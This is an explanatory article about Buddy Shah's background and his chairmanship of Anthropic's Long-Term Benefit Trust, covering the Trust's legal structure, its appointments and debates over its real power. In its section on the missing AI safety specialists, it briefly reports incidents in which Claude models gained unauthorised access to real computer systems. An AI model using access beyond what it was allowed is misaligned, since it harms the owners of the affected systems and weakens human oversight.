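# Neil Buddy Shah as chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

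## Buddy Shah's career and the founding of the Trust

Neil Buddy Shah is a physician and development economist who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), an organisation that works with governments in low- and middle-income countries to reduce disease. Since 2023 he has also chaired the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The Trust is designed to have five trustees. They hold no Anthropic shares, do not sit on its board, and influence the company mainly by electing most of its directors.

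That influence matters more now that the public can buy Anthropic's stock, which began trading on 19 November 2026. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, published that day, Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out that the founders keep 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters while the Trust appoints most directors, and asked who can say no when profit and mission conflict. Shah and his fellow trustees fill four of the seven board seats, whereas stockholders in an ordinary company elect the whole board. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report published in German by Bilanz, called the Trust's influence enormous and noted that Anthropic had not then disclosed the rules that govern it.

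### From medicine to global health

Shah grew up near Scranton, Pennsylvania, where his father, who trained in India, worked as a radiologist. He took a bachelor's degree in economics at Harvard, a medical degree at Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York and a master's in international development at Harvard's Kennedy School. According to GiveWell's *Introducing our new Managing Director* (2020), he also worked in the World Bank's unit for governance and public sector reform and at the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a centre at MIT known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. He had gone to medical school to help underserved patients. But as he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Harvard Pals Unite to Tackle Tough Causes* (2016), he grew frustrated with "seeing one patient at a time" when larger systems were causing their problems.

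Shah started IDinsight, a research non-profit, in 2011 with three Kennedy School classmates, Andrew Fraker, Esther Wang and Paul Wang. Ronald Abraham joined them soon afterwards as a fifth partner. The money came from a donor who had sent Shah what he called a mysterious email. He and two of the others took a cheap bus from Boston to New York, made their pitch and left with a promise of $100,000.

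IDinsight measures whether development programmes work, on behalf of the people who run or fund them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Data at the Speed of Life* describes its aim as research cheap and quick enough for a charity to correct a programme midway. Its tools include randomised trials, machine learning and a large system for collecting data in rural areas. By 2016 IDinsight had 40 projects under way for Unicef, the Gates Foundation and others. Shah's 2020 farewell letter, *Transitioning from my role as IDinsight's CEO*, highlighted its work for governments, including support for a new ministry of monitoring and evaluation in Ghana and help with a national platform for public data in India. He also wrote that IDinsight's evidence was instrumental in getting hundreds of thousands of vulnerable girls into school. That is a departing founder's account, and he cited no study for it.

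He did not really leave. Shah went on to chair IDinsight's board for six years, until Abraham succeeded him on 12 March 2026, and he remains a board member. By then, according to IDinsight (2026), the organisation had more than 250 staff and six offices. (The biography on its website, IDinsight's *Neil Buddy Shah*, still gives the old title.)

In July 2020 Shah became managing director of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar and directs donors' money to them. GiveWell already knew him well because it had worked with IDinsight and supported it with grants. His new job included strategy and talking to the wider development world, which GiveWell had never made a priority. GiveWell wanted him to meet the leaders of development institutions, publish its findings more widely and find grants to fund jointly with others.

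Shah stayed at GiveWell for just under two years. CHAI hired him in April 2022. Cheney (2022), in *Neil Buddy Shah, managing director at GiveWell, joins CHAI as CEO*, reported that GiveWell planned to direct $1 billion a year by 2025, but that Shah saw few cost-effective organisations with good evidence behind them that could absorb $50 million or more a year. CHAI, which had worked with governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America for two decades, was a candidate to become one. Shah told Cheney that he wanted to connect that reach with the new philanthropic money "hungry for saving lives cost-effectively". He took over from two interim chief executives on 14 June 2022. In *Neil Buddy Shah has been appointed CEO*, GiveWell called him "a strong champion of impact maximization".

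Cheney also called Shah a leader in effective altruism, which she described as the use of evidence to guide better grant-making. That description fits the part of the movement Shah comes from. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many have favored malaria nets and vaccines. Others concluded that the most pressing problem was the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Nothing in Shah's career before 2023 puts him in that group. His known contact with AI up to then was using machine learning in poverty research.

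### "Accidents of birth"

Shah traces his choice of career to reading *A Theory of Justice*, by the philosopher John Rawls, as a first-year student. Rawls asks readers to design a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing where in it they will be born, or with what talents, sex or ethnicity. Shah told Samarthya-Howard (2024), in the interview *We work through the government and private sector*, that this made him think of his cousins in Tanzania and India, whom he visited every summer. They had similar genes to his and parents who cared as much as his did, but very different opportunities. He concluded that a person's position is largely an accident of birth, and decided to spend his working life on "erasing those accidents".

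Shah had given much the same explanation before. In 2016 he went further, arguing to The Chronicle of Philanthropy that even intelligence and the capacity for hard work can be matters of genetic luck, so people largely do not deserve their place in society. He also referred to the "accident of birth" in his 2020 farewell letter. The explanation is more believable because he gave it to different audiences over eight years than it would be from a single interview.

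Rawls, however, wrote his book largely against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the greatest total benefit. Shah's other commitment, to the most improvement per dollar, is closer to that view. Shah presents the two commitments as one line of thought, that birth distributes opportunity unfairly and that data can be used to find where money will undo the most of that unfairness.

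Shah's discussion of reading glasses in the 2024 interview shows how he reasons. He admitted they are "not a sexy topic". He began with cost per disability-adjusted life year, a unit that lets health economists compare illnesses that kill with conditions that only impair. Glasses cost roughly $150 to $400 for each such year saved, which is comparable to the vaccine against cervical cancer. Next he considered income. Tea pickers and people who sew earn more when they can see their work clearly, and he estimated the gain at about $20 to $50 per philanthropic dollar. He warned that CHAI was still working out the size of the effect and how well it carries from one country to another. Then he asked how many people had the problem (500 to 800 million, depending on how one counts) and how far other funders had neglected it. Effective altruists commonly rank causes this way, by scale, neglect and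 tractability.

He was also careful about weak evidence in his own favour. In South Africa, clinics were dispensing 20% more glasses within a couple of months of a CHAI programme. Shah pointed out that this was only a before-and-after comparison, and that CHAI still had to see whether the rise lasted and how it compared with places without the programme.

All of this concerns global health. Shah had chaired the Trust for a year when he gave the interview, and he did not bring up AI or Anthropic in it. One can reasonably infer that he would apply the same thinking to overseeing an AI company as he does to glasses. His published remarks about the Trust are short and mostly concern the people it appoints.

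### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, but the idea dates from the company's founding. The investment documents for its first major funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" with a right to elect directors starting in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for flaws in the design and fix them.

The Trust built on Anthropic's existing legal form, a Delaware public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company may weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 the company described this weighing as something the law permits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains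 the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a requirement to balance the three. Both descriptions can be right, because directors who must balance these interests still have wide freedom in how they do it.

Anthropic objected that this freedom comes with no pressure to use it. Only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock. The people with power over a director therefore have a financial reason to prefer that the director not put the public first. Anthropic thought this was tolerable for most companies, because customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect how a deal affects them. But people outside the deal can also be harmed or helped by it, as when a factory pollutes a river. Economists call these effects externalities. Anthropic expected AI to produce them on an unprecedented scale, from economic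 disruption to threats to humanity as a whole, before the law caught up.

So Anthropic set out to change who its directors answer to. It intended the Trust for extreme cases, not for day-to-day business or ordinary commercial strategy, where it saw little conflict between profit and public benefit. Anthropic said, for example, that the Trust could ensure that the company's leaders have reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting being first to market above everything else.

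### Class T stock and the phase-in

The instrument is Class T stock, a special kind of share that only the Trust can hold. Anthropic created it in 2023 at the close of its third major funding round. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the stock carries no economic rights and no vote on the matters that go to stockholders generally. It does give the Trust the right to elect and remove certain directors.

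That right grew in steps. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement for the company, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would at first elect one of five directors, later two, and finally three. Each step depended on the passage of time or on how much money Anthropic had raised, but the Trust was to elect a majority within four years regardless. The board has since grown to seven seats, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists four for the Trust, two for holders of common stock and one for investors with preferred stock.

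Anthropic gave two reasons for going slowly. It regarded the Trust as an experiment and wanted room to correct mistakes. It also believed that a young company works best with few people to answer to, and that checks become more important as the company's effects on society grow. Because the Trust was an experiment, Anthropic also added "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

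Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Bilanz reports that the Trust can block important decisions, but in their 2023 descriptions Anthropic and its lawyers claimed only a right to notice, not a veto.

The Trust is legally a "purpose trust". Most trusts benefit named people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. This one serves the same purpose as Anthropic, and the public cannot easily sue to enforce it. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They mention no such right for the public, even though the Trust was created because the public lacked leverage.

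### The first trustees and their chair

Anthropic's board chose the five founding trustees after a search that took a year:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute with long ties to the US military
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil Buddy Shah of CHAI, as chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend
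- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects

From then on the trustees were to elect their own successors, to one-year terms. Morley and colleagues compare this to how a non-profit hospital's directors choose new directors, and say the short terms subject trustees to frequent review by their peers. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Anthropic does not pay trustees in stock or give them a share of its profits. It said in July 2026 that they receive money only for their time and service.

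These rules guard against the most obvious conflict of interest, but the people whom the Trust was meant to hold to account did select its first members. Whether that matters depends on how far the Trust has since moved away from its founding group. Its membership has changed almost completely. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees and one vacancy in October 2026, and only Shah remained from 2023. If the one-year terms have run as Anthropic described them, his colleagues have renewed his place about three times.

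The reason he became chair is unknown. Anthropic's 2023 announcement put "Chair" in brackets after his name without explanation, and did not say whether the board or the other trustees had chosen him. Anthropic said it had looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits in all five trustees, and listed their fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Shah plainly belongs to the last. He had founded one organisation and was running another, which is useful experience for leading a new body with no precedent. He also shared a background in effective altruism with at least one other trustee, Robinson. Either fact might have contributed to his selection as chair, but no one involved has said so publicly.

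The chair's duties are only a little clearer. Shah speaks for the Trust in public, and he supplied the statement when it gained new trustees, including Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and when it appointed Vas Narasimhan to Anthropic's board. Like the other trustees, he advises the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and its effects on society. The Skoll Foundation's biography, *Neil Buddy Shah*, calls the Trust Anthropic's "oversight Board". Taken literally, this overstates his position, since the directors oversee the company and the trustees choose most of the directors.

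Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers attributed any extra power to the chair when they described the Trust in 2023. On that evidence, Shah's vote counts the same as any other trustee's. A casting vote or control of the agenda would appear in the trust agreement, but loops noted on 7 October 2026 that the agreement was not public. A casting vote would matter because the Trust has four members and an empty seat, so the trustees can split two against two.

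## Whom the Trust has appointed and what Shah says it is for

Between 2024 and Anthropic's stock market listing, the trustees appointed three people to the company's board, and very probably a fourth. By the time of the listing, every founding trustee except Shah had left.

| Person | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Directors** | | | |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of Confluent, a data software company | May 2024 | 22 May 2026 |
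| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | |
| Chris Liddell (probably the Trust's choice) | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | 13 February 2026 | |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 14 April 2026 | |
| **Trustees** | | | |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
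| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism when he left | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of the California Supreme Court | 21 January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | 9 July 2026 | |
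| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | 21 October 2026 | |

### The directors

In January 2026, Shah said that Kreps and Hastings "have strengthened Anthropic's governance", but this gave little indication of why Kreps was chosen.

Shah explained Hastings's appointment at more length. According to Anthropic, he cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had run Netflix for more than 25 years and served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. He had also just given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. Some of his other giving is in Shah's field, including support for farmers in East Africa and a scheme he helped start in Rwanda that offers smartphones at a tenth of the US price.

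Narasimhan, a physician, also has a background in global health, having worked early in his career on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programmes in India, Africa and South America. Shah said Narasimhan had "spent his career stewarding breakthrough science responsibly". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, cited his experience overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the most heavily regulated industries.

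Anthropic said who had chosen Hastings and Narasimhan and published a statement from Shah each time, but it did neither for Liddell. Daniela Amodei, rather than Shah, praised his record in technology, public service and governance. Liddell had been deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) added that he had played a key role in taking General Motors public, which was useful experience for a company nine months from its own listing.

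The case that the trustees chose Liddell rests on a process of elimination. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. The board then had seven members, so the Trust must have appointed at least four, but Anthropic had named it as the source of only three (Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan). The other members were Liddell, Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario Amodei (the chief executive) and Yasmin Razavi (a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital). Of these, loops assigns Razavi to the investors' seat and the Amodeis to the two seats that common stockholders fill, which leaves Liddell as the fourth Trust appointee.

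Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first came to the same answer in an online comment on the Trust. After another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, corrected him, he now thinks Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. If so, the Trust's majority in April included the company's president, which would make it a much weaker check. But Kingston offers no evidence for this reading, and in the same comment he still lists her among the directors stockholders elected. Liddell is the better guess, though neither of Anthropic's announcements settles it.

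### A majority for 38 days

If the trustees did choose Liddell, four of the seven directors were their appointees for 38 days, from 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, to 22 May, when Kreps stepped down. loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest. On that assumption about Liddell, Kreps's departure left three directors appointed by the trustees (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three others (the two Amodeis and Razavi).

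The empty seat changes who wins a close vote. On a full board, the Trust's four directors can outvote the other three even when the chief executive opposes them. With six directors, the same disagreement ends in a three-three tie. Under the charter that loops described in October 2026, the chief executive broke the tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei's side would therefore have won a vote that it would have lost if a like-minded successor had filled Kreps's seat.

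Amodei presumably could not break a tie in a vote on his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest. But a tied motion ordinarily fails, so he would keep his job anyway.

Directors need not vote in blocs according to who elected them, and no split vote on Anthropic's board is publicly known. The count matters mainly in the kind of extreme case that Anthropic created the Trust for.

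The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by appointing someone. loops wrote that they "should really get on filling that vacant seat". In late October, five months after Kreps left and three weeks before the listing, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, still listed one vacancy on the board. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor since. Leaving the seat open for so long is strange because the Trust's majority depends on it, though finding a director for a company going public may well take months, and the trustees had their own vacancies to fill over the summer.

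On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the Trust's directors "will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board. "Authorized members" includes empty seats. The Trust had four of the seven seats but only three of the six sitting directors, so an investor could read the sentence correctly and still wrongly think the Trust's directors could outvote the others that week. Kingston's answer was "Kinda" when he asked whether the Trust now elects a majority, as Anthropic had promised it would by September 2027.

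It is unclear whether the tie-break remained in the charter after the listing. loops was describing the charter as it stood on 7 October and expected Anthropic to amend it again just before the shares began trading. If the new charter has no tie-break, a three-three split would block the proposal, which would help the Trust's directors stop a decision but not make one.

### Replacing the founders

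The Trust has not had its full five trustees since December 2023. Matheny left that month to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. More than a year passed before anyone replaced either of them.

Shah, Bahl and Robinson were therefore the only trustees in office when Kreps and Hastings joined the board, although Christiano may have taken part in the search for Kreps before he left. When Liddell and Narasimhan joined, the trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar. Shah is the only trustee who was in office for all four appointments, so he has probably had more influence than any other trustee over who sits on the board, whatever his formal powers as chair.

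Fontaine was the first new trustee. He had worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Shah told Anthropic that this experience would help guide the company as AI affects global security. Fontaine said that conversations with both Amodeis and the Trust's team had convinced him that Anthropic took AI's challenges seriously. His account suggests that when the trustees consulted the company, as they are required to, the candidate met the executives whom the Trust exists to check. He may still be fully independent, but a candidate the Amodeis distrusted would struggle to get through such a process.

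Bahl and Robinson left on 21 January 2026, the day Cuéllar joined. Anthropic (2026) said only that they had concluded their terms. Shah thanked them for helping to build the Trust "from the ground up" and said he was proud of what the three had built. He explained the choice of Cuéllar by saying that AI was reshaping the balance of power between nations and the Trust needed people who understood that. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had served in three presidential administrations and had co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models.

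Shah wanted Bernanke for his eight years leading the Federal Reserve, and especially for his handling of the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic added that Bernanke would contribute his insight to the company's economic research. Helping with a company's research is quite different from overseeing the company, and a trustee may find it more awkward to confront managers as he becomes more useful to their staff.

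Stubbs is the first physicist on the Trust. He was on the team that discovered that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and he serves on JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Kahn reports that Shah cited Stubbs's experience leading large scientific collaborations across universities, government and the national laboratories. Stubbs had also dealt with Anthropic from the customer's side. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI and helped secure its access to leading models, including Claude. He gave up that role less than three weeks before he joined the Trust but remains on the faculty's AI committee, so any conflict of interest would mostly be a matter for Harvard.

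### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar's case is more serious because he left the Trust after about seven months, in August 2026, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He joined the Trust planning to return to Stanford that summer and run two programmes there, so he probably did not have the Anthropic job in mind at the start.

Trustees hold no Anthropic stock, so that they have no financial reason to please the company, but the prospect of a senior job there gives them one. Anthropic's announcements about trustees mention no waiting period between serving on the Trust and joining the staff, and Cuéllar evidently did not have to wait long. Nobody has produced evidence that the job affected anything he did as a trustee. But he was in office when the Trust added Narasimhan in April and Bernanke in July, and it is not public when he and the company began discussing the job.

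One such move could simply mean that a well-qualified man found a post that suited him, but after a second, the Trust would start to look like a route to a job at Anthropic. The Trust could easily prevent this by barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a year or two after they leave, and by requiring them to step aside as soon as job talks begin. Shah does not appear to have commented publicly on Cuéllar's departure or on whether the trustees have considered such a rule.

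### What Shah says the Trust is for

Shah does not seem to have given a long interview or talk about the Trust, or written about it at length. The record of his views consists of a handful of statements, each a few sentences long, nearly all from Anthropic's own announcements.

Shah gave his fullest account of the mandate when the Trust appointed Narasimhan. He told Anthropic that the trustees are there to choose directors who will ensure that the company "responsibly balances" its mission against what it owes stockholders. On this account, the trustees leave the balancing to the directors they choose.

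Shah's wording stays close to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which had already used the phrase "responsibly balances" for what the Trust must secure. The announcement also includes the people the company affects, whom Shah leaves out, most likely for brevity.

"Balance" also commits him to very little. A director can't learn from it how much revenue to give up for a given reduction in risk, or what to do when a competitor is about to release a stronger model. Anthropic gave a more specific example in 2023, which was putting careful testing ahead of being first to market. Shah has not publicly described a case in which he would want the board to choose the mission over the stockholders. He may have good reasons for discretion, since naming his limits would tell the company's managers how far they could go. But outsiders cannot check whether the trustees have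 any such limits.

Elsewhere Shah describes the job more as giving advice. Fontaine was to help "guide Anthropic", and Cuéllar to help it "navigate" a world in which governments were adopting AI rapidly. The Trust does have both tasks, but they call for different temperaments, because someone who may have to replace a director must be willing to lose the confidence that a good adviser keeps.

Shah made his other general statement when Bernanke was appointed in July 2026: "The institutions built around this technology will matter as much as the technology itself." This is weak evidence of what Shah in particular thinks, though it fits his decision to give up treating patients one at a time because he thought larger systems were making them ill. Liddell had said almost the same thing about governance when he joined the board in February, and Bernanke made a similar point in the same announcement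 as Shah. They may all believe it, or the same communications staff may have helped write all three statements.

He was more concrete about what he wants in a trustee, praising Bernanke's "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" during the financial crisis and calling that the standard for the Trust. The Federal Reserve is a demanding comparison. Its governors serve terms of up to 14 years, while trustees need their colleagues to renew them every year. The Fed's chair also has to explain decisions to Congress, and Bernanke began holding regular press conferences in 2011. Shah has so far explained the Trust's decisions in press releases.

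### The missing AI safety specialists

In these statements Shah talks about global security, geopolitics, economics and science, but not about catastrophic accidents or AI systems that escape human control, both central concerns of AI safety research. The people he has helped appoint do not specialise in those problems either.

Stein-Perlman raised this objection in the discussion that Kingston later revived. He counted Matheny and Christiano as the Trust's two AI safety experts and worried that the Trust would lose them without finding others, and would also choose directors from outside the field. That happened, and none of Christiano's successors has a comparable record in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the Trust represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but alignment and loss of control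 less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, more bluntly called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Some of the newer trustees have engaged with AI and its risks. Kingston points out that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He presumably takes the risk seriously, but that doesn't mean he can tell whether a company has tested for it properly. Stubbs uses AI in his research every day and has written about how to keep such research reproducible when models give different answers to the same question. That is a technical problem, but a very different one from loss of control. Cuéllar had perhaps the most relevant experience of the newcomers, from his work on California's AI policy, and he now works for Anthropic.

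Anthropic argues for a broader Trust on the grounds that advanced AI will affect far more than technology and business. When Fontaine joined, it gave health, international security and the working of democratic institutions as examples. The argument is reasonable, because in 2023 Anthropic had listed national security risks and large-scale economic disruption among the harms it feared, and Fontaine and Bernanke know more about those than most alignment researchers do. Trustees do not test models themselves, and they can ask experts for help. Outsiders may also be more independent, because alignment is a small field in which many people know each other. Christiano, for example, had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI. Bernanke had a full career before Anthropic existed and hardly needs its approval.

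The Trust's directors have the same gap. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run or financed very large companies, and Narasimhan knows how a regulated industry proves that a product is safe, but none of them is an AI researcher. If Dario Amodei, who is one, told the board that a new model was safe to release and an outside group disagreed, the three would have to decide whom to believe without much technical knowledge, and the trustees who elected them would be no better placed to judge their decision.

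Such questions already arise in practice. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later said it was planning an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. Such a review supports the argument that a board can bring in outside expertise. But someone on the board or the Trust still has to know what to ask the reviewers and notice if the answers are evasive.

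The argument for breadth also does not explain why a group of five does not include even one AI safety specialist. In the prospectus, as in 2023, Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise. The Trust and the board each have an open seat, so Shah and his colleagues could meet the objection without asking anyone to leave.

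## Whether the Trust could act against Anthropic's owners and managers

Adding a safety specialist would achieve little if Anthropic's owners could take away the Trust's powers or the company's managers could ignore the Trust. Critics have raised both possibilities, but for three years outsiders could not check them because Anthropic kept the agreement that governs the Trust private. Anthropic made the agreement public on 26 October 2026 by filing it with its prospectus. The Wall Street Journal's complaint that the rules were secret, which Bilanz had published four days earlier, was fair at the time.

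### Overriding the trustees

In 2023 Anthropic described three ways to change the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the board or with the stockholders, and the company expected most changes to be made this way. Under the third, the failsafe, a supermajority of stockholders could act alone. Morley and colleagues explain that the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained the right to elect more directors. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages.

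In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) based his argument on that omission. If a few investors held enough votes between them, they could abolish the Trust the first time it cost them money. They might not even have to vote, because trustees who knew about the threat could avoid provoking them. He could also think of no reason for Anthropic to withhold a simple percentage unless it would make the Trust look weak.

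That last step was reasonable but not conclusive, since private companies rarely publish agreements of this kind. Stein-Perlman accepted that someone should perhaps be able to step in if the trustees stopped functioning or did something illegitimate, but he objected that outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could do so.

Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said that year that Amazon and Google, the company's best-known investors, held no voting shares and so would not count towards any supermajority. Holders of stock from an earlier funding round, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought, would not count either. This left open who did hold the votes.

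Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, quotes a clause from Anthropic's old charter in which one route to changing the Trust required 85% of the voting power. That threshold applied from one year after the Trust gained its full right to elect directors. The site's entries disagree on whether the threshold took effect in November 2024 or November 2025. The later date is more likely, because the Trust was due to gain the right to elect a majority of directors in November 2024. An 85% threshold is fairly strong protection, since holders of just over 15% of the votes could block a change by this route.

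The charter changed again in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that let stockholders override the Trust. Stockholders could convert the Trust's special shares into ordinary ones only if the Trust agreed. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

Since the listing, the trust agreement and the new charter set the rules, and the old 85% figure should not be assumed to still apply. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes presumably come from Class E stock, a new class for staff other than the founders, which has no economic value and carries votes only on certain limited matters. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties, but gives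 no figures.

Stein-Perlman worried that investors who wanted more profit could override the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, others can indeed override them, but the people now best placed to do so are the company's founders, two of whom run it, with the support of their employees.

Employees could refuse to follow managers who defied the Trust, and many people join Anthropic because they care about its mission. But in the best-known precedent, OpenAI's staff revolted against the board after it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Investors also put heavy pressure on the board. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Anthropic employees whose wealth depends on the company's shares may well side with a popular chief executive against a few trustees they have never met.

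### What the trustees know

Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain major actions. loops gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the company's shares, and presumes that the notice is meant to let the Trust's directors try to stop such actions.

The trustees also learn about safety through the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for assessing and limiting the risks of its models. Anthropic's board consults the Trust before changing the policy. The version in place in 2024 required the company to share the results of its main safety evaluations promptly with the board and the Trust. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also had to report to both every quarter on how well the company was following the policy and where it was falling short.

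One reader told Stein-Perlman that he had overlooked these reporting duties as a form of oversight. Stein-Perlman welcomed them but thought them much less important than power over board seats. Their value is limited because the reports come from the company the trustees are supposed to check. A quarterly report on deficiencies is useful only if the officer who writes it finds them and is willing to admit them.

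The current policy gives the trustees a stronger power in one situation. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. But if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates much of the risk anyway, so that Anthropic's adds relatively little, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

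This is a real veto, and it covers the argument a company in a race is most likely to use, that somebody will produce a dangerous model anyway. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research. He also thinks the company is unwilling to slow down alone. Managers who believe both things will often be tempted by that argument.

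The veto may also be part of what Bilanz meant when it reported that the Trust can block important decisions. But it is in a company policy, which is easier to change than a charter. If the managers judge whether a report relies "heavily" on the comparison with competitors, they decide whether the trustees get a vote. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains the approvals before it proceeds.

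### Rights the trustees may not use

Legal powers matter less if the people who hold them are afraid to use them. Stein-Perlman drew this lesson from OpenAI, where formal control turned out to differ from practical control. Some of his readers suspected that even Anthropic's board had much less practical power than the company's leaders and employees.

One reader argued that Amazon and Google must have known the Trust could not make Anthropic stop work, since nobody would put billions into a company that might stop for months or years. Another replied that investors often accept some chance of losing everything when the expected return is high. The reply is better, because the investments show that Amazon and Google thought a long pause unlikely, not that they knew it was impossible.

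The Trust was due to gain the right to elect three of Anthropic's five directors in November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce a majority of Trust-appointed directors until April 2026, about 17 months later. Stein-Perlman believes that Daniela Amodei held one of the seats that passed to the Trust and that the trustees left her in it, though he admits he has no clean source for this. The trustees may have been satisfied with the existing board, but so long a delay in calm conditions gives little reason to think they could act quickly in a crisis.

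The trustees' legal duties may also constrain them. As Morley and colleagues describe those duties, the trustees have to see to it that Anthropic serves its mission while still seeking a profit. A trustee therefore can't treat profit as irrelevant, and managers facing a hostile Trust could argue that the trustees had neglected this part of their duty.

They might even make that argument in court. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can all enforce the trust agreement. The trustees are meant to oversee the founders, but the founders don't have to meet the ownership requirement that makes suing much harder for outside stockholders. According to Sharma, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing, and keep it until the case ends. The calculation leaves out the founders' special share and any shares that trustees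 own. Before the listing, Reuters put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so a qualifying stake would cost many billions of dollars.

### Pay and personal ties

Anthropic described the trustees as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission when it announced Bernanke's appointment. The most important protection of that independence is the ban on trustees owning Anthropic stock. The company is worth more than a trillion dollars, so even a tiny holding could give a trustee a large personal stake in the next product launch.

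Trustees' fees are less dangerous because they do not rise with the share price. A fee could still influence a trustee who depended on it and wanted another term, but the risk is smaller because the other trustees, not Anthropic's managers, decide on renewals. Shah also has a full-time job at CHAI, so he presumably does not depend on the fee.

The company's part in choosing the first trustees is harder to defend. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that founders who care about the mission may pick people who will protect it, or people who will not give them trouble. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

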